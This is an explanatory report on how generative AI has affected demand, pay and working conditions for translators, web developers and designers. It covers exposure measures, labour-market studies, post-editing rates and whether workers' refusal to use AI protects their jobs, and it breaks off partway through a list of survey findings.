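# Generative AI and the work of translators, web developers and designers, and whether refusing to use it protects their jobs

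## What does it mean for a job to be exposed to AI, and what counts as refusing it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Translators, web developers and designers sell the same things, so economists have watched these three occupations closely since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The first studies found that translators lost work and web developers gained it. Some professionals have responded by refusing to use AI. Whether refusing keeps them in work longer depends partly on what tasks they do, who pays them and what exactly they refuse.

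### The work and who pays for it

Translators convert text from one language into another, while interpreters do the same with speech. A translator reads the source closely, rewrites it (usually in their native language) so that it reads like an original, preserves the facts and style, builds glossaries of technical terms, and revises. Nearly all translators use software. A translation memory is a database of previously translated sentences that the translator can reuse. Machine translation software drafts the whole text, which a translator then corrects in a process called post-editing. Translators and interpreters together held 73,900 jobs in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. About 28% of these workers were self-employed, 15% worked in education and 7% in hospitals. Schools and hospitals hire many interpreters, so the freelance share among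 translators alone is probably higher than 28%.

Web developers meet clients to decide what a website should do. They then write its code, test it, connect it to things like payment systems, watch its traffic and fix what breaks. Back-end developers handle the underlying structure, and front-end developers handle the parts that visitors see. Most web developers are employees. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, 18% of the 87,400 web developers in 2025 were self-employed, and the largest group, 21%, worked for firms that design computer systems.

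Design covers at least two occupations. Web and digital interface designers decide how a site or app looks and how people move through it. They held 132,700 jobs in 2025, and 13% were self-employed. Graphic designers make logos, packaging, advertisements and page layouts. *Graphic Designers*, an entry in the US government's occupation database O*NET OnLine, lists 19 tasks, including choosing the size and style of type, generating images on a computer, researching the target audience, conferring with clients and preparing files for the printer. About 18% are self-employed, according to Firsthand's careers guide *Digital Designers*.

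### Measuring exposure

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. Researchers estimate it from task lists like the one for graphic designers, and they have two main ways of judging which tasks AI could help with.

One way to measure exposure is to ask people who know the technology. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had raters judge whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. They labelled a task E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, including image generators, and E0 otherwise. Their middle measure counts each E1 task fully and each E2 task as half. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of them E1 and four E2, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. By this measure, about 19% of US workers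 were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed.

The raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations, and for many activities they could not see which job the activity belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 apply a similar rubric. Its labels for direct exposure matched the human ones 81% of the time, but only about 15% of tasks were directly exposed, so two raters assigning that label at random at that rate would agree on roughly 75% of tasks. Agreement was much closer once they averaged the ratings over whole occupations and counted the tasks that need extra software. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that such ratings give each task a number with no record of the reasoning behind it, so nobody can check where a rater went wrong.

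The other way is to look at what people already use AI for. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, sorted 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, all from the United States between January and September 2024, into 332 standard work activities. They then gave each occupation a score:

score = sum over its activities of (used enough? 1 or 0) × completion rate × scope × importance

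An activity counts as "used enough" if it makes up at least 0.05% of usage. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished what the user wanted, and scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Importance is the activity's weight within the occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues did this calculation separately for what users were trying to do and for what the AI did, then averaged the two results.

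Interpreters and translators ranked first, with a score of 0.49. According to the components of that score reprinted in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), people were using Copilot for activities that make up 98% of the occupation's work, with a completion rate of 86% and a scope of 57%. Computer occupations as a group averaged 0.29, and art and design workers 0.20. The ranking is more informative than the scores, which shift with the 0.05% cut-off. The low score for design is also dated, because Copilot was bad at generating images in 2024, and Tomlinson and colleagues note that models have improved dramatically since.

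These scores are based on conversations from all users, whatever their job. When a tourist asks Copilot to translate a menu, that adds to the measured exposure of translators. A translator does not reduce that exposure by never using Copilot.

Occupations with high exposure scores did not consistently lose jobs when Broady and colleagues compared the scores with US employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. In 38 of the highest-scoring occupations, employment rose by 4.05% and average wages by 21.7%. In 35 of the lowest-scoring ones, employment fell by about 1% and wages rose by 25%. Interpreters and translators did worse than the rest of the high-scoring group, with employment falling by 9% and wages rising by 14%. Results also differed between occupations with the same score. Proofreaders and technical writers both score 0.38, but employment fell by 33% among proofreaders and rose by 9% among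 technical writers.

These figures cannot show what AI did, because more than half of the period came before ChatGPT and the pandemic fell in the middle of it. The wage data also exclude the self-employed, a large gap in an occupation with so many freelancers. Web developers and graphic designers are not among the 70 occupations in the paper's tables. Still, occupations with equal scores differed so much that it is hard to read exposure as a forecast, and the US government now warns against doing so. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from August 2026, combine five sets of scores, including the two above, into four grades from low to very high. The agency says that a grade does not forecast employment or wages, or estimate how many workers AI will replace. It adds that most of its sources leave out image generation, which makes the grades least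 informative for designers.

### Displacement, productivity and the price of a website

A job's exposure to AI doesn't determine whether demand for its workers will rise or fall, because AI has two opposing effects. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when clients or employers have AI do a task instead of a worker. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when AI lets workers do the same work at lower cost.

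Suppose a group of web developers charges $50 an hour and sells ten small business sites a month. Each site takes 40 hours, so it costs $2,000. AI then halves the time needed, and competition brings the price of a site down to $1,000.

| Situation | Price per site | Hours per site | Sites ordered | Total hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | $2,000 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| With AI, orders rise a little | $1,000 | 20 | 15 | 300 |
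| With AI, orders rise a lot | $1,000 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Orders rise a lot, but half the clients have AI build the site instead | $1,000 | 20 | 15 | 300 |

The developers use the same tool equally well in every row after the first. In the second row they lose a quarter of their work because the lower price attracts too few new clients. When AI halves the hours per site, orders have to more than double for total work to grow. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in orders for each 1% fall in price. If AI cuts the hours per site by 1% and the price falls by the same proportion, total hours change by roughly the elasticity minus one, in per cent, so work grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. The last row adds displacement, which cancels the gain. As AI improves, a gain in work can turn into a loss, at what economists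 call an inflection point.

Cash machines, the usual historical example, took over a core task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tomlinson and colleagues cite the case to warn against assuming that occupations in which AI performs the tasks itself will lose jobs. The case shows that the productivity effect can outweigh the loss of tasks to automation, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

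Pay can move differently from the number of jobs. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that wages can rise when AI takes over the less expert parts of a job and demand for specialists grows, but can fall when AI makes expert skills available to more people, who then compete for the same work. It also criticises exposure scores for measuring whether automation is feasible while ignoring the costs, laws and habits that determine how soon people adopt it.

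### Separating AI's effect from everything else

Orders for translation can fall because of AI or because clients have less money. Many of the studies that try to separate these causes use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period.

Suppose that on an online labour market, a website where clients hire freelancers for individual jobs, translation postings fall from 100 a week to 70 after a new AI tool appears, while postings for work the tool cannot do fall from 100 to 90. The second drop is used to estimate the general slowdown, so the tool's estimated effect is a loss of 20 translation postings a week, not 30.

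This estimate is right only if translation would also have lost 10 postings without the tool. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether postings for the two groups rose and fell together before the tool arrived. The estimate will also be wrong if AI affects the comparison jobs, either directly or because translators who lose orders move into them. Unaffected jobs get harder to find as AI improves. Broady and colleagues did not use this method but suggest it as a next step.

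### Four ways to refuse

Refusal is a decision not to use AI, or not to take work built on it, even though the tools are available. It can take four forms, which affect workers' income differently.

A developer who writes all code by hand, or a translator who works without machine drafts, gives up the productivity effect. The displacement effect remains, because clients can still turn to AI or to a colleague who uses it. A translator can refuse machine translation and still use a translation memory, which is ordinary software.

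A translator may instead turn down post-editing jobs, and a designer may turn down jobs cleaning up images that a client has generated. The client sees this kind of refusal directly. How much the worker loses by refusing depends on how much other work is available, and how much the refusal affects the client depends on how easily someone else will take the job.

Withholding work from AI training is different from refusing to use AI, and someone who does it may still use AI every day. A designer might keep a portfolio off the open web, or a translator might ask for a contract that forbids the client to train a model on the translations. This is meant to deny AI developers training material, so any benefit would come later and depend on how many others did the same.

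Finally, workers can refuse together, through a union, a professional association or a shared boycott. Collective refusal may involve any of the other three kinds. It leaves the client with fewer alternatives, because most of the translators in a language pair are harder to replace than one who turns down post-editing.

Employment status affects how much a worker risks by refusing AI. A freelancer can turn down a job and lose one fee. An employed developer who refuses to use an AI tool their manager requires is disobeying an instruction, and may lose their whole salary. However, the employee has the protection of an employment contract and perhaps a union, which a freelancer lacks.

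Refusal is only one kind of non-use, which can also result from a lack of access, need or training. A survey that records only whether people use AI groups a translator who objects to it on principle with a developer whose employer has banned it and a designer who has never learned how to use it. This can make refusal look more protective than it is if many non-users are specialists whose clients never wanted machine translation. If many were already short of work and training, refusal may look more harmful than it is.

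Refusing AI may be meant to protect the refuser's own job or the number of jobs in the profession. If a market that supports 100 translators shrinks until it supports 80, a translator who refuses AI and has loyal clients may be among the 80. That translator has delayed losing work, but someone else has lost a place because the market still supports only 80. To slow the decline, refusal would have to keep the total above 80, by persuading clients to keep buying human work or by making AI translation harder to get. Refusal could achieve this even if those who took part lost some income.

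## What has happened to the demand for translators?

Translators were losing work to software well before ChatGPT. In the United States, the occupation still grew through the 2010s, though probably more slowly than it would have without free machine translation. It has shrunk in the last few years. Freelancers, the group official statistics cover least well, seem to have lost the most.

### Machine translation before ChatGPT

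Attempts to automate translation go back to an experiment on an IBM computer in 1954. Frey's *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* describes what followed. Interest grew during the Cold War because the West wanted to read Russian scientific papers, but research funding fell after the ALPAC report of 1966 questioned whether machine translation was feasible. Babel Fish, one of the first free online translation services, appeared in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006 and was released as a phone app in 2010. Its translations improved quickly after it switched to a neural network in 2016.

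Google's 2016 upgrade reached some languages before others, which gave economists a natural experiment. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, a study of one of the world's major freelancing platforms, reports a considerable drop in translation jobs for the upgraded languages. Work on standardised texts fell more than work on creative ones. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the number of routine translations sold fell by 13–20%.

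Salaried jobs changed less. *Not lost in translation*, a 2023 paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Writing for the company that supplied the data, Marques (2023) reports in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* that vacancies for translators changed little over those years. One possible reason is that a client can stop ordering small jobs as soon as a free tool is good enough, whereas an employer with a translation department may take years to shrink it, and may still advertise when someone leaves.

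### Jobs that never appeared

Google Translate's effect on employment across a whole country is harder to measure, because everyone could start using it at the same time. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) summarises research by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two economic historians at Oxford, who instead compared 695 local labour markets in the United States by how much interest people showed in Google Translate after 2010. Employment of translators and interpreters did worse where interest was higher. Frey estimates that between 2010 and 2023 this led to about 28,000 fewer jobs than the country might have had without widespread machine translation.

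Most of these jobs were never created, rather than lost, as the occupation was still growing for much of the period. It had about 78,300 jobs in 2023, so the shortfall is a little over a third of that total.

A simple comparison of places could mislead. People might turn to Google Translate because their area has few translators, in which case the shortage would be causing the use of the software. Or an area with growing foreign trade might need more of both, which would hide any harm to translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable. This is some third factor that changes how much people use the software but can't affect translators' jobs in any other way. Researchers then calculate:

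effect of adoption = difference in job growth linked to the instrument ÷ difference in adoption linked to the instrument

If adoption is 10 points higher in the areas where the instrument predicts more of it, and translators' job growth there is 5 points lower, then each point of adoption reduces growth by half a point. This estimate depends on the assumption that the instrument affects translators' jobs only through adoption, which nobody can fully test. Llanos-Paredes and Frey still found the negative relationship when they used this method. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis in places or on outcomes where machine translation should make no difference. An apparent effect there would have suggested that something else was influencing the results.

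They found a similar pattern for language skills in general. Employers in areas with high use of machine translation posted noticeably fewer advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German, though the declines were smaller in IT and engineering. This drop in demand for bilingual staff makes it less likely that firms stopped hiring translators because they had bilingual staff, rather than machine translation, to do the work.

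The estimate of 28,000 is still rough. It extrapolates from differences between local areas to the whole country, so it leaves out any effect that was the same in every area. Translators also send their work electronically, so when a company in Chicago starts using Google Translate, the translator who loses the order may live in Ohio. A comparison of local areas will miss that loss.

Bureau Works, a translation software company, objects that jobs may have moved abroad, because hiring foreign freelancers became easier over the same years. The company has an interest in making this objection, but it is reasonable. An American translator who loses a client to a cheaper colleague in Brazil looks the same in US employment data as one who loses a client to Google Translate. But this could explain the whole result only if jobs moved abroad faster from the areas that used Google Translate most, and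 if the instrument was also correlated with that movement.

The study also says little about generative AI, since ChatGPT was available for only the last year or so of the period.

### US employment and pay since ChatGPT

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer interpreters and translators in 2025 than in 2023. The older figures in this table come from two articles in Slator, a trade news site, published in 2018 and 2025.

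| Year | Jobs | Share self-employed | Median pay of employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 68,200 | – | $46,120 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% | $57,090 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% | $60,170 |

The total fell by 4,400, or 5.6%, in two years. Multiplying the totals by the self-employed shares gives about 25,100 self-employed workers in 2023 and 20,700 in 2025, and roughly 53,200 employees in both years. By this estimate, almost the whole decline was among the self-employed. The exact split is uncertain because the shares are rounded and come from different editions of the bureau's handbook, but the estimate fits the idea that clients cut freelance orders before employers cut staff.

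The bureau counts translators together with interpreters, so the fall among translators alone is probably larger. If half of the 78,300 were interpreters and their number did not change, a 5.6% fall in the total would be an 11% fall among translators. Some evidence suggests that interpreters are keeping their jobs while their working conditions get worse. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

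The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) dates the first slowdown to around 2010, when Google Translate took off, and the decline in the number of translators to the last five years. Interpreters and translators' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. That drop somewhat overstates the loss of jobs, because the share also falls when other occupations grow, but the number of translators has fallen too. The newsletter's data leave out freelancers.

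The evidence on pay is less clear. The Financial Times finds that translators' usual pay has, for the first time, dropped below the average for all US workers and stayed there. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives translators a median of $60,170 in May 2025, 18% above the $50,980 median for all occupations. The two sources probably disagree because they use different averages. Very high earners raise the mean for the whole economy but hardly affect the median, so an occupation's pay can be below the mean and above the median.

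In 2016, translators' median pay was 25% above the median for all workers. It rose by 5% between 2023 and 2024, to $59,940 according to Slator, but by only 0.4% the following year, so it fell after inflation.

The bureau's growth forecasts have fallen much more than its employment counts. In 2016 it expected the occupation to grow by 18% to 80,300 jobs by 2026, more than twice as fast as employment overall. It now projects growth of 2% between 2025 and 2035, or 1,500 jobs, against 3% for all occupations. It expects about 6,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

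Interpreters would account for much of the growth the bureau still expects. It mentions the military's need for linguists and rising demand for sign language on video calls. Its forecast for translators relies on the judgement that computers cannot yet match human work in most cases, and that may not remain true through the decade. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, cites John Zimmerman, whose Swiss non-profit has used AI to translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles. He thinks machine output is good enough that leaving out the human has become a serious option across the industry, especially for internal documents and product lists, though not for an encyclopaedia. The Financial Times also reports that more companies are starting to drop the human check.

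### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Online labour markets record each job as a client posts it, so they gave the earliest evidence of ChatGPT's effects. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) collected 1.6 million jobs posted on a leading platform between September 2021 and August 2023. They grouped the jobs into 1,082 submarkets by the skills clients asked for, then used difference-in-differences to compare submarkets whose skills were close to what a language model can do with the other submarkets.

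After ChatGPT appeared, job postings in the exposed submarkets fell by 22.1% relative to the others, bids from freelancers by 16.8% and the value of completed contracts by 31.5%. These figures are logarithmic coefficients read as percentages; the exact falls are about 20%, 15% and 27%. Each job attracted roughly 15% more bids than before. Clients cut their postings immediately and kept cutting, while freelancers left gradually, so those who stayed faced more competition for the remaining jobs.

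The exposed submarkets also include a great deal of programming, although people often quote these results as evidence about writing and translation. Liu and colleagues give separate estimates for exposed work that isn't mainly programming, which is the group closest to translation. In that group, postings and bids both fell by about 21%, and bids per job rose by about 9%. Competition therefore increased, but by less than in the headline result. A good part of the extra competition was in programming, because freelancers from other fields moved into it with ChatGPT's help.

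Freelancers who depended entirely on exposed work, and kept doing it, earned 20.8% less on the platform than those in unexposed work. At average earnings, this is about $1,230 a year. Most of the freelancers (92%) came from developing countries. Freelancers who moved towards programming avoided the loss, but most of them already had good ratings and earnings, so the move may not have been open to everyone.

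Liu and colleagues checked their method by pretending that ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, and found no effect at that date. A bigger problem for the method is that freelancers who lose work exposed to AI may bid for jobs in the comparison group. The data also cover only one platform and end nine months after ChatGPT's release. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023), a narrower study, found that translators on one platform accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs.

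The decline continued after these studies ended. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Oxford Internet Institute figures cited by the Financial Times. These figures have no comparison group, so some of the drop may reflect a weaker market for online work in general.

### Surveys of translators

Most freelancers find clients through agencies or contacts, and neither platform data nor wage statistics capture that work. Surveys reach some of these freelancers, but the results depend on who chooses to answer and on whether translators know why a client has stopped sending them work.

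The best-known survey is already old. The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, questioned its members and other authors in January 2024. Among the translators, 36% had lost work because of generative AI, 43% said it had reduced their income, and 77% expected it to hurt their income in future, according to The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the sample as 787 members of a translators' organisation, but that number includes the writers and illustrators, so the translators' percentages come from a smaller group. A union of authors also attracts many translators of books, who are not typical of people translating contracts or manuals. Its members also had a reason to respond, because the union was campaigning for AI developers to pay them.

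For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed a different kind of translator at the end of 2025, inviting all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association. Of these, 499 started the questionnaire and 175 finished it. Just over half the respondents were independent, 92% were certified, and nearly 80% had more than ten years' experience. Most worked from English into French, a pair that AI handles relatively well.

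Many respondents reported losing work to AI, and many had clients who insisted they use it. When asked whether AI had made them think of leaving the profession, 29.4% said yes, 52.8% said no and 17.8% were undecided. But more respondents felt positive than negative about the technology itself, and 44% had mixed feelings.

Bowker and Rodrigues point out that independent translators may be especially motivated to answer the survey because AI threatens them most, which would make the results look worse than the reality. But people who have already given up translation are less likely to be on an association's mailing list, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. About 6% of members completed the survey, so it is impossible to tell which bias is larger.

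Surveys elsewhere used different questions but found similar worries. Bowker and Rodrigues note that 66% of translators in a 2025 British study expected to stay for at least five more years. In France, only 9% were considering a change of career in 2022, though low rates and a lack of work were already common complaints. According to Colliander, 36% of Swedish translators told the union DIK that AI had made it harder to get work, 46% said it was pushing down pay, and a third had changed career or were thinking about it. Like the British survey, this one came from a union with an interest in the subject. But the Swedish employers' organisation Almega, which has no such interest, also sees anecdotal signs that demand for translators has fallen.

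Salaried translators are now at risk too. The Canadian federal government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to lay off 25% of its staff by 2030.

### Does cheaper translation create more work for people?

Some people in the industry argue that machine translation helps translators in the long run. When translation is cheap, companies enter more foreign markets, and some of the translation they then need has to be of a quality that requires a human. Marco Trombetti, chief executive of the translation company Translated, told The Next Web that all of its customers who use machine translation on a large scale also spend more on human translation. This may well be true of those customers, but companies expanding abroad would buy more of both anyway. The claim also leaves out companies that stopped paying for translation, since they are no longer customers.

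The argument runs together the number of words translated, the industry's revenue and the number of people it employs. These have moved very differently.

The amount of text being translated has grown enormously. Colliander reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month and has more than a billion users. Cheap translation also has economic value. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) discusses research which found that when eBay introduced English–Spanish machine translation in 2014, US exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17–21%. But eBay's sellers didn't hire translators for those listings. Nearly all of this new translation is work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

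Revenue has grown far more slowly. According to Frey, the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, a 10% rise that was less than inflation. *L2 Chinese-to-Spanish Professional Translation in China* (2025) cites figures from the research firm CSA Research, which estimated the worldwide industry at $51.6–52.9 billion for 2021 and forecast $54.8–57.7 billion for 2022. The US and worldwide figures for 2021 would give the United States about 70% of the market, so they almost certainly define the industry differently and shouldn't be combined. Direct sales of machine translation brought in only about $1.4 billion in 2025, because most people get it free or as part of another product. The amount of translation can therefore grow enormously without adding much to the industry's revenue.

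Even growing revenue need not mean more jobs. The number of translators a market can support depends on three things:

jobs = words translated × share for which clients pay a person ÷ words each translator handles

According to figures that the head of a Beijing translation school presented in June 2026, companies in China now deliver almost 30% of translation tasks entirely by machine and about 40% by post-editing (樊, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily). Suppose that people once did all of these tasks, that post-editing takes half as long as translating and that the remaining 30% takes as long as ever. The same amount of text would then need half as much human labour (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). To keep translators as busy as before, the volume of work that clients bring to professional translation companies would have to double, and the trillion words a month translated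 on Google Translate don't count towards that volume.

The Chinese figures give the optimists some support. The number of people working in translation rose by 0.9% to 6.867 million even though the industry's output fell in 2025. Output may have fallen less than reported, because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation, but money that moves to those companies mostly pays for software. The headcount is more than 90 times the US figure, so it must include many people who translate only occasionally, and it doesn't measure how much work each person has.

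The figures for 2025 no longer support the view that translators have avoided large job losses. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June 2024 that such losses had not happened, which was reasonable at the time because the number of translators in the US had been rising for years.

### Experienced translators and newcomers

Demand has held up better for some specialists than for people starting out. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, follows four translators. One of them, Anna, runs a small company that mainly does medical work. Its income halved in the pandemic but has recovered to 600,000–700,000 yuan a year, close to its earlier level. Its top rate for a day's interpreting is now 8,000 yuan, up from 3,500 in 2017. Rates for ordinary written translation have fallen to 150–200 yuan per thousand characters. The 2017 figure was 350–500 yuan,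 but that was for high-end work, so the comparison exaggerates the drop. Foreign companies were also cutting back in China at the time, so AI is not the only cause.

The simple jobs that beginners used to learn on are disappearing. Clients now want translators with years of experience, which beginners have fewer ways to get. Established translators may also be less willing to train them. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student placement, nearly half told Bowker and Rodrigues that AI had made them less willing or unwilling to do so.

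In 2025 the Monterey institute in California, one of the world's most prestigious schools for translators, announced that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. Many commentators blamed AI, but a school can close for financial reasons that have little to do with its graduates' job prospects, so the closure is weak evidence that demand has fallen. It will leave fewer places to train for the specialised work that clients still pay people to do.

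## How has the translator's work changed?

Translators who still have work spend more of their time correcting machine drafts and less translating from scratch. Agencies typically pay 40–50% less per word for this work, and some have cut their rates by more. A translator has to work much faster to earn the same per hour, which is hard to do without missing errors. Translators who choose AI tools for themselves are often happier with them than those who receive machine drafts from an agency.

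### A post-editing job, step by step

Most post-editing reaches freelancers through agencies, which find translators for clients and manage the work. Suppose a company sends an agency a 3,000-word product manual. The agency loads it into software that divides the text into segments, usually one sentence each. If the translation memory holds an earlier translation of a segment, the software inserts it. A machine translation system drafts the rest within minutes.

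The translator then opens a file with the original on one side and what looks like a finished translation on the other. For each segment, they read both and decide whether the draft means the same thing as the original. They accept the draft, change a few words, or delete it and start again. Then they check that technical terms are consistent, read the whole translation once more and send it back. The agency may do its own check before the client gets it.

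Someone translating from scratch first works out what a sentence means and how to say it in the other language, so when they revise, they know why they chose each word. A post-editor has to judge a machine's wording without knowing why it was chosen. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means questioning both texts at once, which he finds two or three times harder than translating.

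Post-editors have to look for mistakes like the one the literary translator Yoann Gentric describes in The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026). In 2022, he gave the translation program DeepL a sentence from an American novel, "Bright, sharp night air, bracing". DeepL's French version described the air as "vif et vif", or "lively and lively", which anyone correcting the draft would have caught.

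He tried again in spring 2026 and got "L'air nocturne était vif, pur et vivifiant". This is good French, but it adds a verb (*était*, "was") that the English doesn't have, and so loses the clipped rhythm of the original. Gentric's own published version has no verb. The change in rhythm matters in a novel, though it wouldn't in a manual, and a post-editor would have to notice it in a sentence that reads perfectly well.

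As AI drafts improve, obvious mistakes become rarer and the remaining ones get harder to see. A marketing translator says this in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), and adds that AI's errors are especially hard for people who don't work with languages to spot.

### What current systems still get wrong

Some errors come from missing context. In 2024 the academic publisher Springer Nature used DeepL to translate a book about Marx into German, and the software translated "capital" in the chapter headings as *Hauptstadt*, a capital city. The publisher told The Guardian that such errors are rare and that this one came from a small pilot that has since ended. The software probably had too little surrounding text to identify the right meaning. Systems that can process a whole book at once should make this kind of error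 less often.

Other errors arise when a sentence has to do more than convey its meaning. Trombetti, the chief executive of Translated, gives the Italian example "Solo tre parole: non sei solo". Translated literally, it becomes "Just three words: you are not alone", but the phrase after the colon now has four words. A translator who noticed could write "you're not alone". Fictional dialogue is harder to repair. Katy Derbyshire, who translates German novels into English, found that the lines AI wrote didn't suit the characters speaking them.

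Peng Tianyang, the head of the Beijing translation school whose figures appeared earlier, said in June 2026 that AI still struggles with deeper meaning, specialist vocabulary and languages that have little training data, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. But CIOL members reported in January 2026 that AI had improved much faster over the previous year than they expected, including in Arabic and Chinese. The institute now thinks the profession's standard warning about non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of them.

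Peng also says that the quality of AI translation is unpredictable, and this affects a post-editor's work more than any one type of error. If a draft of 100 sentences contains one serious mistake and nobody knows where, the translator has to check all 100. A better system reduces the time spent on corrections, but not the time spent reading the draft and comparing it with the original, unless the client accepts the risk of an unchecked text.

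The time needed also depends on the type of text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (*Beyond the surface*, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 30 trainee translators as they judged AI translations of literary and tourism texts. The trainees looked more often at the literary translations, and for longer each time. Experienced translators may read differently, but the result suggests that a single discount for all post-editing will underpay translators for some kinds of text.

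### Rates, and the speed needed to match them

Petr Čermoch translates television subtitles from English into Czech. He told the Financial Times that a large agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. To earn the same per hour, he would have to work 3.3 times as fast (5 ÷ 1.50).

At these rates, a 45-minute episode brings in $225 for translation or $67.50 for post-editing. If translating it takes nine hours, the subtitler earns $25 an hour. Post-editing pays as well only if the same episode takes 2.7 hours. If it takes four and a half, the subtitler has doubled their speed and earns $15 an hour. In general:

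change in hourly pay = (new rate ÷ old rate) × (new speed ÷ old speed)

Other cuts have been smaller. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts told the Financial Times that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half. Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium in mid-2024 for *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* and found that agencies paid them, on average, about 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation. German publishers typically offer two to eight euros a page for post-editing, about a quarter of what they pay for translation, according to The Guardian.

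| Work | Rate for translating | Rate for post-editing | Speed needed for the same hourly pay | Hourly pay if speed doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV subtitles, English to Czech, per minute | $5 | $1.50 | 3.3 times | 40% lower |
| Books for German publishers, per page | about four times as much | €2–8 | 4 times | 50% lower |
| Legal, financial and academic texts, per word | – | about half | 2 times | the same |
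| Belgian freelancers, English to French, agency rate per word | €0.09 | €0.05 | 1.8 times | 11% higher |
| Belgian freelancers, Dutch to French, agency rate per word | €0.10 | €0.06 | 1.7 times | 20% higher |

Translators' accounts of how much faster they work vary widely. Laura Radosh, who translates from German into English in Berlin, told The Guardian that post-editing took her as long as translating from scratch, so she would have no time savings to make up for a lower rate. Translators in Mao and Zheng's *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (2026) were more positive. Productivity was the most common reason they gave for using generative AI, and about half of the interviewees who had post-edited before found its drafts easier to revise than those of older machine translation. These accounts are impressions rather than timed comparisons, so they don't give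 an average gain in speed.

Trombetti puts a typical translator's output at about 3,000 words a day, a beginner's at 1,500 and the very best at perhaps 6,000. At 3,000 words in an eight-hour day, a translator has a little over three minutes for a 20-word sentence. If the rate per word halves, earning the same income takes roughly 6,000 words a day, which leaves about 96 seconds a sentence. After a cut as deep as Čermoch's, it takes about 10,000 words a day, which leaves 58 seconds. That may be enough if most of the draft needs no changes, but it leaves little time to look up a legal term or rewrite a joke.

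The quoted rate can also overstate what a translator receives. Agencies often pay less, or nothing, for segments that resemble ones in the translation memory, and they did so in 80% of the post-editing arrangements that the Belgian freelancers described. Suppose a 1,000-word job pays €0.05 a word, but the agency treats 200 words as already translated and pays nothing for them. The translator receives €40 instead of €50 and still has to check that those 200 words fit.

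Payment by the word also makes the translator bear the cost of a poor draft. Some Belgian freelancers complained of receiving texts that needed extensive rewriting, without warning or any change in the fee. An agency that paid by the hour would bear that cost itself and have more reason to use a better system. Of the 81 freelancers who told Girletti and Lefer which method suited post-editing best, 59 chose an hourly rate. But for their work with agencies, they mentioned payment per word of the original about seven times as often as payment by the hour.

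Only 21% of those who post-edited for agencies were satisfied with the income from it. But just 33% were satisfied with what agencies paid them for translation, so post-editing explains only part of the discontent. Agencies' translation rates have stayed at around €0.10 a word since 2018 while prices in general have risen, so the fee for the same text now buys less, even for a Belgian translator who never post-edits.

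### How much of the work is post-editing?

In 2021 post-editing was already the fastest-growing service that European language companies sold, according to ELIS (2021), an annual survey of the industry. It was still a distant second to human translation. Later surveys of translators show it as a substantial minority of their work:

- In the UK in summer 2024, post-editing made up 23.5% of the translation work of members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a professional association. A third did none, and 18% said it was more than half of their work.
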